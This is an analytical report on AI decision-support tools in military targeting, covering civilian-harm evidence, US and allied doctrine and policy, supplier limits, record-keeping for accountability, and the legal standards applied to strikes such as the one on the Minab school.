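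Shabibi acknowledges the rule changes, adds that the military used private contractors more, and says secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. Shabibi also observes that more strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. However, we would expect the same increase from looser rules. Maven may have contributed, but these figures give little reason to think it caused most of the rise.

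### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters argue that these systems protect civilians. The IDF told the Post, without giving figures, that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson, also without giving figures, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

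The argument is reasonable in principle, because software can compare more sources than an analyst can, notice people whom a tired screener misses and estimate who is near a target. In an April 2018 strike in Somalia, an American task force mistook a woman and a child for one adult man and killed them both, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023). A program that reliably counted two people might have led someone to stop the strike. Maven had been in Somalia for four months by then, but no public record shows whether it played any part.

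A second argument is that machines are not swayed by emotion. The senior officer who called himself a rubber stamp for Lavender also told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about grieving soldiers, but if grieving or angry commanders set the threshold, their judgment will affect how every score is used.

Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America makes a third argument, that wars will be shorter and kill fewer people if Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities faster. The Gaza war had lasted 14 months when the Post published this. Its length does not support his argument, but does not refute it either, since the war might have lasted even longer without AI.

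Better information protects civilians only if commanders use it to refuse or change strikes. Sources told +972 Magazine that Israeli target files stated how many civilians an attack on a home would probably kill. They said a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" let officers strike any target if the strike was expected to kill five or fewer civilians. More accurate estimates would have moved some homes above that limit and others below it, but would not have saved families in homes that stayed within it.

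The United States would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent to keep the minimum death toll in Somalia at 25 while the number of strikes rose to 153. Airwars' figures show no improvement on that scale. AI could still have brought a smaller benefit that looser rules cancelled out. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a study of 884 air operations from 2007 to May 2025 that linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and how much harm commanders may accept. Any test of AI's benefits would have to hold those rules constant.

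### What the strike records leave out

Even when the public knows that AI took part in an attack, the important step may be missing from the public account. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work when helicopters hit them. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

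If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and somebody then mistakenly judged it to be a threat. Maven's involvement does not establish whether the commander gave the detection too much weight or whether any vehicle approaching the raid would have drawn fire, whoever spotted it.

Strike counts and casualty lists can show how many civilians a campaign killed and whether the toll changed. To attribute a change to AI, investigators would also need to know which strikes used it, at which step, and what the software recommended. To attribute it to over-trust, they would need to know what evidence reviewers could see, which of it they opened, how much time they had, and what their orders allowed. They would also need the recommendations that reviewers rejected, which a list of strikes leaves out.

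The military may not have kept a record of AI's part in its strikes. Central Command acknowledged that Maven had helped find the targets of American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked what part AI had played, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

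## Who is responsible for a strike under military doctrine and policy?

Under US doctrine the commander is responsible for a strike, whatever software the staff used to prepare it. "Responsible" here means having the authority to decide and having to answer to superiors for the decision, which is separate from legal liability. The rule applied to the 2024 strikes in Iraq, even though Central Command did not know what part AI had played in them. Most policies on military AI either repeat this rule or deal with autonomous weapons, and they contain much less on what a commander must know about a recommendation before approving it.

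### What a commander can delegate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition, makes the joint force commander ultimately responsible for validating targets. The commander can delegate validation to the targeting coordination board, normally chaired by a deputy, the operations chief or a component commander (such as the head of the air, land or sea forces). A designated representative can approve the prioritized target list. Component commanders can usually change the plan on the day of execution if conditions require it.

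Commanders can delegate targeting work, but they keep the final responsibility. Vetting is an optional second opinion from the intelligence agencies. Under the doctrine, their answers clarify how uncertain a target is but are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A commander who gets a favourable answer is therefore as responsible as one who never asked. The command's lawyer must be immediately available at every level, but also only advises.

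This arrangement prevents a commander from blaming an agency or a lawyer for the decision to strike. Targeting doctrine therefore provides little guidance on the responsibility of an analyst or agency whose mistake led to the decision. An agency that left a record unreviewed for ten years would answer for that under its own rules, if at all.

The U.S. Army manual also calls targeting a command responsibility, and says the commander creates the environment that determines the quality of the work. The commander affects that quality by setting deadlines and deciding how many people check each target.

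### What the doctrine contains on automation

An appendix on automation in the 2018 edition describes automation bias fairly well, though it never mentions that term or artificial intelligence. The Joint Chiefs urge commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, but warn targeting specialists against relying on automation for their expertise. In their example, when one computer passes a weather forecast directly to another, the person using it may not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may take a risk based on expired information. The remedy they prescribe is to ask a specialist whether the automated data is suitable.

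An old facility record can mislead staff in the same way. The appendix also discourages stand-alone systems because they interrupt the flow of targeting data. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 remarks about the school were reportedly in a system not connected to the main database. Both warnings had been in the doctrine for more than seven years by then, so the failure there was at least partly in practice.

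The Pentagon revised the publication in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but has released neither edition. Bloomberg reviewed the 2026 edition, and NDTV carries its account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That edition warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

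A new chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress will require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

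The official was describing present practice, so the two statements are compatible. But the change would affect what a commander is responsible for. A commander who approves each strike answers for that decision, so an investigator would need the evidence behind the particular target. A commander who monitors a system answers mainly for having chosen suitable limits and for being ready to intervene, so an investigator would need the system's settings, its test results and details of how the watch was staffed.

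The new edition calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. None of the passages that Bloomberg quotes specifies how much oversight is enough. One passage suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. That would help confirm a building's coordinates, but matching sensor data may not show who now uses the building.

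### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision support?

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass reviews, which check that the people commanding and operating them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

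The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time, rank or number of sources. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew defending against an incoming missile cannot deliberate as long as a board considering a strike on a warehouse, but campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control." The reviews also examine the weapon's design, so a system that gives officers every opportunity to exercise judgment can pass even if the officers who later use it approve everything.

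The directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. The department can develop an autonomous weapon if the proposal passes a demanding senior review or qualifies for an exemption. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. The 2026 targeting doctrine does use the phrase, but as a description of current practice.

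Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive omits decision support systems because officials wrongly presume that such systems preserve human judgment. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to software that generates targets or recommends lethal force. The directive already covers recommendation functions built into a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify and prioritise possible targets for an operator. It appears not to cover a separate platform like MSS, which sends orders to weapons but is not one itself.

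Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also want a wider definition, for a different reason. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they point out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does: select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Software that commands a group of drones could soon do that, so they would count the software as a weapon system in its own right. They also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine.

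Their definition would not solve the problem that concerns Rosen and Anderson-Samways. It still requires that no human intervenes, so MSS would fall outside it as long as an officer clicked "accept", even if the officer accepted everything.

Extending the directive to all decision support would be difficult because senior officials could not review every tool as thoroughly as they review an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, and many kinds of software influence a strike in some way, including the map on which staff plot it. A rule limited to tools that nominate targets, identify them or estimate civilian harm would be more practical. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is more cautious, arguing that the directive needs tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous"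 and "operator-supervised".

The Pentagon could settle this by updating the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

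The presidential memorandum adds little on responsibility for strikes. Bondar and Mande read it as placing accountability at every level of command, and it does use those words, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. Its requirement for "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, is more relevant to targeting. For a targeting tool, monitoring outcomes should include finding out afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

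### Are Pentagon programmes following the AI principles?

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people remain responsible for developing and using AI, and "traceable" means that staff must be able to audit its methods and data. Both principles apply to decision support as much as to weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice, emphasizing oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

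The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ten AI projects were applying the tenets. The projects included tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's findings, published on 14 October. Most of the ten officials surveyed had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

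Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to support a general figure. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about an eighth to three quarters. Some projects were also at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because if nobody tracks a detection model after deployment, a commander may not learn that it has become less accurate since the weather changed or the enemy started using different camouflage.

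The tenets are also weak as rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the 2021 document as a memo rather than a department instruction. The division that helps to teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Another memo, in January 2026, set the goal of an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the department. A programme manager can follow the tenets while adopting AI quickly, but the department's leaders support speed much more strongly.

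Civilian-harm policy covers the results of strikes, whichever tools were used. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which assigns duties for reducing, assessing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. Unlike the AI tenets, it is a formal instruction. Assessments and investigations under it could uncover an AI-related error even if no AI policy covered the tool, provided that the command had enough specialists to do the work. Central Command did not have enough before Minab. The Joint Staff named a stronger emphasis on reducing civilian harm as one of the two main changes in the April 2026 targeting doctrine.

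### Allied policy and the UN talks

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, dates from November 2021, more than three years before the alliance began using its own version of MSS. In it, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting because US doctrine defines a target more narrowly. NATO's definition includes areas and groups of people, and the effects it covers include changes in attitudes. People using the same system may therefore be working under different rules. If an American officer accepts a target that a Dutch analyst nominated in MSS, investigators may need to know which doctrine each was applying.

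British policy goes further in assigning responsibility for AI specifically. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires clearly established human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. Its directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and makes designated senior officers responsible for carrying it out. This helps identify who accepted a tool into service, but it doesn't settle who should have noticed that a particular record was out of date.

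The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that endorsing states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Including approvers is valuable because the final approver in a targeting cell may never have operated the software. The declaration also calls for data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit. It is not legally binding, and a country could comply with the training clause by providing very little training.

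On 4 September 2026, the last day of a session of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from the draft text, three people familiar with the closed talks told The Washington Post. According to RTVI's summary of the report, the deleted passages required predictable and reliable operation, consideration of ethics, and a human check of AI-selected targets before a strike. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper, so their reasons are not public. One possible objection is that a check on every target would rule out the automatic modes that some air-defence systems have had for decades.

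Keeping the deleted clause would still have left much of the problem with decision support unsolved, because an officer who glances at a label for a few seconds has arguably checked the target. The clause would have mattered mainly for weapons that attack without any human check.

The draft was advisory. In November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them, without deciding whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision support: including it in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or having no special process. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed and use what diplomats have already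 learned about human oversight. Adding decision support to the existing talks would save time, but those talks focus on the moment of attack, and decision support can introduce an error months earlier.

### Can a supplier set limits on use?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a company may restrict how a commander uses its model. Anthropic held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A developer has good reason to set such a condition because it knows how its model fails and may discover new flaws before its customers do.

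The government holds that the chain of command sets the limits. The June memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver. The argument for this is also strong, because a commander who answers for an operation cannot have a supplier switch off a tool halfway through it, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that a US appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

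Neither position does much about over-trust. Anthropic's condition would be met if a person approved each strike, however little that person had checked. The government's rule covers who controls the software, but a commander who fully controls a tool can still misunderstand what it does. The ban on unapproved changes could help investigators, since the government should know when a supplier has materially altered a model, but it could also delay the withdrawal of a faulty model.

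### What must the record contain?

If commanders are responsible for every strike, naming the commander does not explain how a particular strike went wrong. To hold a commander to account usefully, superiors must be able to reconstruct what the commander knew, what the staff checked and what the software contributed.

The Pentagon already requires this kind of record from its software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. There seems to be no published equivalent for target nominations, although a classified one may exist.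 An investigator might so find it easier to learn which model wrote a piece of targeting software than which model proposed a particular target.

The ammunition depot example shows what such a record would need to include. Suppose the force bombs all five sheds and kills workers from the food cooperative in two of them. The commander is responsible for the strike, but at least five people or organisations had some control over the outcome.

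| Who | What they controlled | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The entry listing five ammunition sheds | Date and source of the last review, and any later report that contradicted it |
| Software supplier | The models, rankings and warnings | Version in use, test results and which checks the software does not make |
| Analyst | Acceptance of the nomination | Evidence opened, time available and any doubts |
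| Lawyer | Advice on whether the strike was lawful | Facts assumed, questions asked and the answers |
| Commander | Approval, deadlines and staffing | Information seen, warnings overruled and reasons for not waiting |

These entries would distinguish cases that look the same to an outsider. If the data owner received a report about the cooperative but didn't enter it, the analyst may have done nothing wrong. If the report was in the folder and the analyst never opened it, the analyst should explain why, unless the commander had allowed only 30 seconds per target. If the analyst raised a doubt and the commander struck anyway, the commander bears most of the responsibility.

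Military records are most likely to lack the supplier's entry. In the Minab case, Palantir and some of Maven's users had different ideas about whether the software was meant to catch outdated intelligence. A contract can settle who was right, but analysts rarely read contracts. If users were shown a plain list of the checks the software does not perform, and the list was saved with each version, an investigator could determine whether those users had reason to expect a warning.

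Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement, and preserving logs and the AI's written reasoning. Naming one person would make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else had checked. But if that person is usually a junior officer, the rule could protect the general who set the pace, so the named person should have the power to delay the strike. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that did not determine its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this and want the Pentagon to buy systems whose written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers.

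Logs have a similar weakness. They can show that an analyst opened a photograph for 12 seconds, but not whether the analyst looked at the football pitch in it. Staff who know that investigators will read the log may open every file without studying any. But a log can prove that nobody opened the photograph, which is often what investigators most need to know. Software can automatically record when files are opened, so logging need not slow down a dynamic strike. Written reasons take longer, so a watch officer tracking a moving launcher may have to dictate them afterwards.

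Someone outside the operation, such as an inspector general, a court or a congressional committee, also has to be able to read the record. Under doctrine, the commander answers to superiors, who may share responsibility for the conditions in which the commander made the decision, for example if they set the deadline or cut the staff. Members of Congress asked repeatedly for the Minab findings, and months later the Pentagon had still not released them.

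## When is it lawful to rely on a machine's recommendation?

Doctrine makes a commander answerable for every strike, but whether a particular strike was lawful depends on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. That law does not forbid acting on a machine's recommendation, but it requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to check the target as far as they feasibly can. Relying on software is therefore lawful if they have made those checks and have good reason to trust the software on the question it answered. Lawyers disagree about how much checking this takes, and about whether someone who honestly trusts the software too much can be guilty of a crime.

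### Which duties bind the United States?

Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the targeting rules most fully. The United States has ratified the Conventions but not the Protocol. The Conventions mostly protect people in enemy hands, such as prisoners, and contain few rules on choosing targets. The main targeting rules therefore bind the United States as custom, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as law.

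| Duty | What it requires | Status for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives | Custom |
| Presumption in doubt | Treat people and normally civilian objects as civilian if their status is in doubt | Customary status disputed, but Pentagon policy since July 2023 |
| Precautions | Take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to verify the target | Custom, which the Pentagon reads as a duty of diligence |
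| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated | Custom |

A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) stresses the quoted phrase, which is important when relying on old records. In the depot example, the two sheds became civilian once the shells had gone and the food cooperative had moved in, regardless of what the database listed.

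The presumption in doubt protects against bad recommendations only if somebody has a doubt. The Protocol sets no percentage, so if software gives a 90 percent chance that a man is a fighter, the remaining 10 percent may or may not count as doubt. Staff must still make any feasible check that could reduce it. The depot's old entry lists five ammunition sheds without any sign of uncertainty, so an officer who trusts it has no doubt to resolve. The duty to verify protects the cooperative's workers better because it applies even when everyone is confident.

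### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a targeting decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. This standard allows for pressure and uncertainty. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg took a similar approach to General Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly expected a Soviet pursuit. The tribunal acquitted him of that charge because, on the information he had, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

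Under modern law, a commander's belief must be honest and also one that a competent commander in the same position could have held. Whether a belief passes the second test depends largely on what information counts as "available". A strict reading would include a recent satellite image that the officer could have obtained in ten minutes, even if it never appeared on the officer's screen.

States differ on what the law requires attackers to know before an attack. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, reports that Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, interpret the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilians' daily movements. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires good-faith decisions based on the information available at the time, and says that poor military judgment does not by itself violate the duty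 to take precautions.

What is feasible also depends on rank. The head of an agency can order a review of every record on Iran, which a watch officer cannot do. So an officer may have acted reasonably in relying on a label while the people who maintained the database or chose the software's settings did not. The duty covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them.

### Dorsey and Bo's argument

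Many officials and lawyers regard decision support as fairly harmless because a person can correct its mistakes. Dorsey and Bo dispute this. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law gives its duties to people, who can meet them only by assessing the information for themselves.
2. Decision support software shapes that information, and according to reports from Gaza it has taken on part of the work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets.
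3. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias, including automation bias, weaken users' ability to verify what the software shows them.
4. A human approval therefore does not, on its own, show that the attacker complied with the law.

An essay from the Lieber Institute supports the first two steps. It argues that lawyers tend to picture a rational decision-maker in control of the technology, but that a system's output can affect how officers classify people even if it never labels anyone a lawful target.

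The third step is the least certain because experiments have found very different rates of deference, but the conclusion does not depend on that step. An approval shows only that someone agreed, even if a human analyst prepared the whole folder. If the third step is correct, approvals are even weaker evidence of compliance.

For proportionality, suppose the staff know about the cooperative. Software predicts that a daytime strike on the depot will kill six workers. The command has set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value of ten, and a strike expected to kill more than that needs higher approval. The officer approves the strike because six is below ten.

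Even if the estimate of six deaths is right, the officer may have broken the law. If the sheds are empty at night and the force can wait, it should strike at night, because feasible precautions come before any weighing of deaths against advantage. The officer must also consider the value of destroying the depot. Six deaths might be excessive if the corps has already moved most of its shells to the wood. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI may reduce such judgments to numbers, though she presents this as part of a longer trend. Armies used cut-offs and casualty models before they had AI tools.

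The argument is even stronger for the outdated record. If the officer has seen only the database entry, the approval adds no verification.

### Have commanders always relied on others?

The law does not require a general to count the shells in a depot personally. A commander can reasonably rely on an analyst with a good record, so defenders of AI tools ask why software should be different. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, argues that Israel uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which other staff corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review the target.

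A commander may rely on a program for the inputs to a proportionality judgment. For example, the commander may accept a program's blast estimate just as they would an engineer's, provided there is good reason to trust the program for that type of building. But only the commander can decide whether the expected deaths are excessive.

For the outdated record, the reply works only if the later checks use another source. The Israeli officers who described 20-second checks also disputed that the promised corroboration took place. A commander can ask an analyst when somebody last looked at the sheds, but a label on a screen shows that date only if its designers included it.

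### Can AI be one of the feasible precautions?

Supporters of AI can argue that the duty to verify favors its use. If an army owns software that can compare a record with this week's images in a few minutes, that comparison is probably feasible, and skipping it could breach the duty.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) takes a useful middle position, arguing that human oversight remains essential but that some precautions can and sometimes must be taken outside the operator's role. A force can take these precautions when it decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, chooses a method for sorting them, selects the features the software will use, classifies each candidate, and locates the target. In a system like Lavender, for example, removing civil defence workers from the training examples of Hamas members would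 protect people before any operator saw a name.

Software could also improve a proportionality judgment by finding people the staff had missed. The commander would then have to use the new estimate, even if it made a convenient strike unlawful. A recommendation about the depot counts as verification only if the tool used information other than the old entry.

Whether software can prompt such checks also affects who is at fault. Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), wrote that systems like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Palantir later said that spotting flawed intelligence was not its job, which casts doubt on whether Maven can do this. If Maven had no such warning in February, staff had to check the age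 of the data themselves.

### Does a quick approval break the law?

The law sets no minimum review time. What is feasible depends on the situation. A few seconds may be enough to review a strike on a launcher in an empty field, but five minutes may be too little if the launcher is beside a block of flats and the officer has to consider who is inside, whether another weapon would do and what the launcher could hit if it escaped.

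A short review is much harder to excuse when the target is a fixed building, such as a depot, and the record on it is old. The building will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who allows only 30 seconds for review needs to show that someone else checked the target recently.

Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if every headquarters approves targets at a machine's pace, inquiries may come to regard that pace as reasonable and accept more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. The concern is realistic. Lawyers compare the officer with a competent commander, not an average one, which should in principle keep the standard from slipping, but investigators learn what competence looks like partly from what armed forces do.

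### Who answers for a mistake?

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes. Individual liability requires a court to establish what a particular person knew or intended.

| Type of responsibility | What an accuser must show | Could honest over-trust be enough? |
|---|---|---|
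| State responsibility | The state's forces breached a duty | Yes, if they omitted a feasible check |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | Usually not, because there may be no crime by a subordinate |
| War crime | Intent or, on a wider view, recklessness | No |
| Dereliction under US military law | A service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it | Yes |

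A state responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate possible crimes by its own forces. Lawyers disagree on whether an honest mistake breaches the rule of distinction. A Just Security article treats the rule as objective, so an attack directed at a school breaches it whatever the attackers believed. The article adds that the United States considers the rule met if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. The disagreement matters less if staff skipped a feasible check, because skipping it is a separate breach.

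Command responsibility may not cover a general who set an impossible pace. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders liable if they "should have known" of their forces' crimes, so the subordinates must have committed a crime. If they all honestly believed the database, there may be no crime for the general to have prevented or punished. Just Security describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. The United States is not a party to the statute.

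For individuals, the dispute is over recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Kumar, however, cites case law from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in the Galić case in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military usually takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately, so recklessness would not be enough.

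Three analysts who approve the depot could therefore face different consequences for the same strike:

- An analyst who trusts the entry and never looks at the recent images is at most negligent.
- An analyst who notices food lorries, suspects that civilians work there and approves anyway may be reckless.
- An analyst who knows that two sheds belong to the cooperative and deliberately targets them has the intent required for a war crime.

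Greater trust in the software makes the first case more likely, because a person who is sure of the label is not aware of any risk. In this accountability gap, civilians die after a preventable mistake and the state may have broken the law, but no individual had the state of mind that a war crime requires. Viveros Álvarez, writing on the Red Cross's law blog, objects that militaries often avoid accountability by claiming they believed a system was reliable. However, a court can reject such a claim if the person had been warned about the system's faults or had deliberately avoided looking for them.

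Recklessness is also easier to find in the approval of a whole list than of a single target. To use invented numbers, suppose each of 1,000 targets independently has a 0.5 percent chance of having become civilian since its last review. An analyst who approves one of them takes a small risk, but a commander who approves all 1,000 can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one is civilian. That alone cannot make the commander reckless, because then hardly any large campaign would be lawful. But if the commander knows the figure and refuses a check that takes little effort and would find most of the errors, the risk becomes much harder to justify. This argument might not succeed in a criminal court, because such courts normally examine a particular attack.

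### How lawyers have judged Minab

Most published analyses agree that the United States failed to take feasible precautions before it struck the school. Just Security stresses that the building was a fixed site that satellites could photograph freely. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the strike cannot be reduced to "a blameless mistake" and adds that forces should never base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. In April, more than 100 US-based international law experts judged that the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

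The 2019 note is harder to assess. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because intelligence analysts had flagged uncertainty about the school. This is a strong argument for state responsibility, since the analysts and commanders all worked for the United States. It is much weaker as a basis for a criminal charge, because a prosecutor cannot combine one person's knowledge with another person's decision to attack.

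In *USA/Iran*, Amnesty International considers the attack grossly negligent and a serious violation of the law if the attackers failed to identify the school. If they knew a school stood beside the base and attacked without measures such as waiting until night, Amnesty considers it a reckless attack that states must investigate as a war crime. The reported facts fit the first possibility better, unless someone in the approval chain knew that the record was unreliable.

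Bo goes further, arguing that the failure was so obvious that it is hard to believe the targeting staff did not at least accept the risk. Gross carelessness can be evidence of recklessness. But the signs of a school were obvious only to someone who looked at a recent image, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them. If they did, their over-trust is a partial defence to the criminal charge and also evidence of the failure to verify.

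A Just Security article argues that a war crimes prosecution is unlikely to succeed on the known facts and proposes a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military justice code. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a particular person neglected a duty, not that anyone meant to hit a school. The article notes that the offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or contractor could not be charged with it. It may also be hard to identify one person who had the duty if every office assumed another had checked.

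The same article raises a separate concern about reports that three missiles struck in succession, because someone might have been able to stop the later ones. If only two struck, and they struck together, as later reporting suggests, nobody could have reassessed the target between strikes.

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran did accept recklessness as enough, and classed the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. As evidence it cited the outdated data and, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, public statements in which American leaders played down civilian protection and legal compliance. Such statements may show what leaders thought of the rules, but not what the people who approved this target knew about it. The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", well below the proof beyond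 reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters account of the report in the Straits Times, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. If so, someone had considered the site recently, and the usual explanation of an old database entry is incomplete. The American officials who described the inquiry to reporters have not mentioned such a tip.

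Specialists have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls it unconvincing in the title, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective, but these missiles were aimed precisely at a building that staff wrongly believed was a military objective.

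The US government has not answered the legal arguments in detail. The State Department gave the findings no credibility, citing the American withdrawal from the Human Rights Council, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump said, "Some mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration continues killing without answers* (2026). A genuine mistake would be a good answer to a charge of deliberately attacking a school, but not to the charge of failing to verify the target.

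Earlier cases suggest that an admission of error may lead to little punishment. After American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They concluded that this was not a war crime because the strike was unintentional, and the personnel received minor discipline. This gap between violation and punishment arose without an AI targeting tool, but software that many people trust could widen it.

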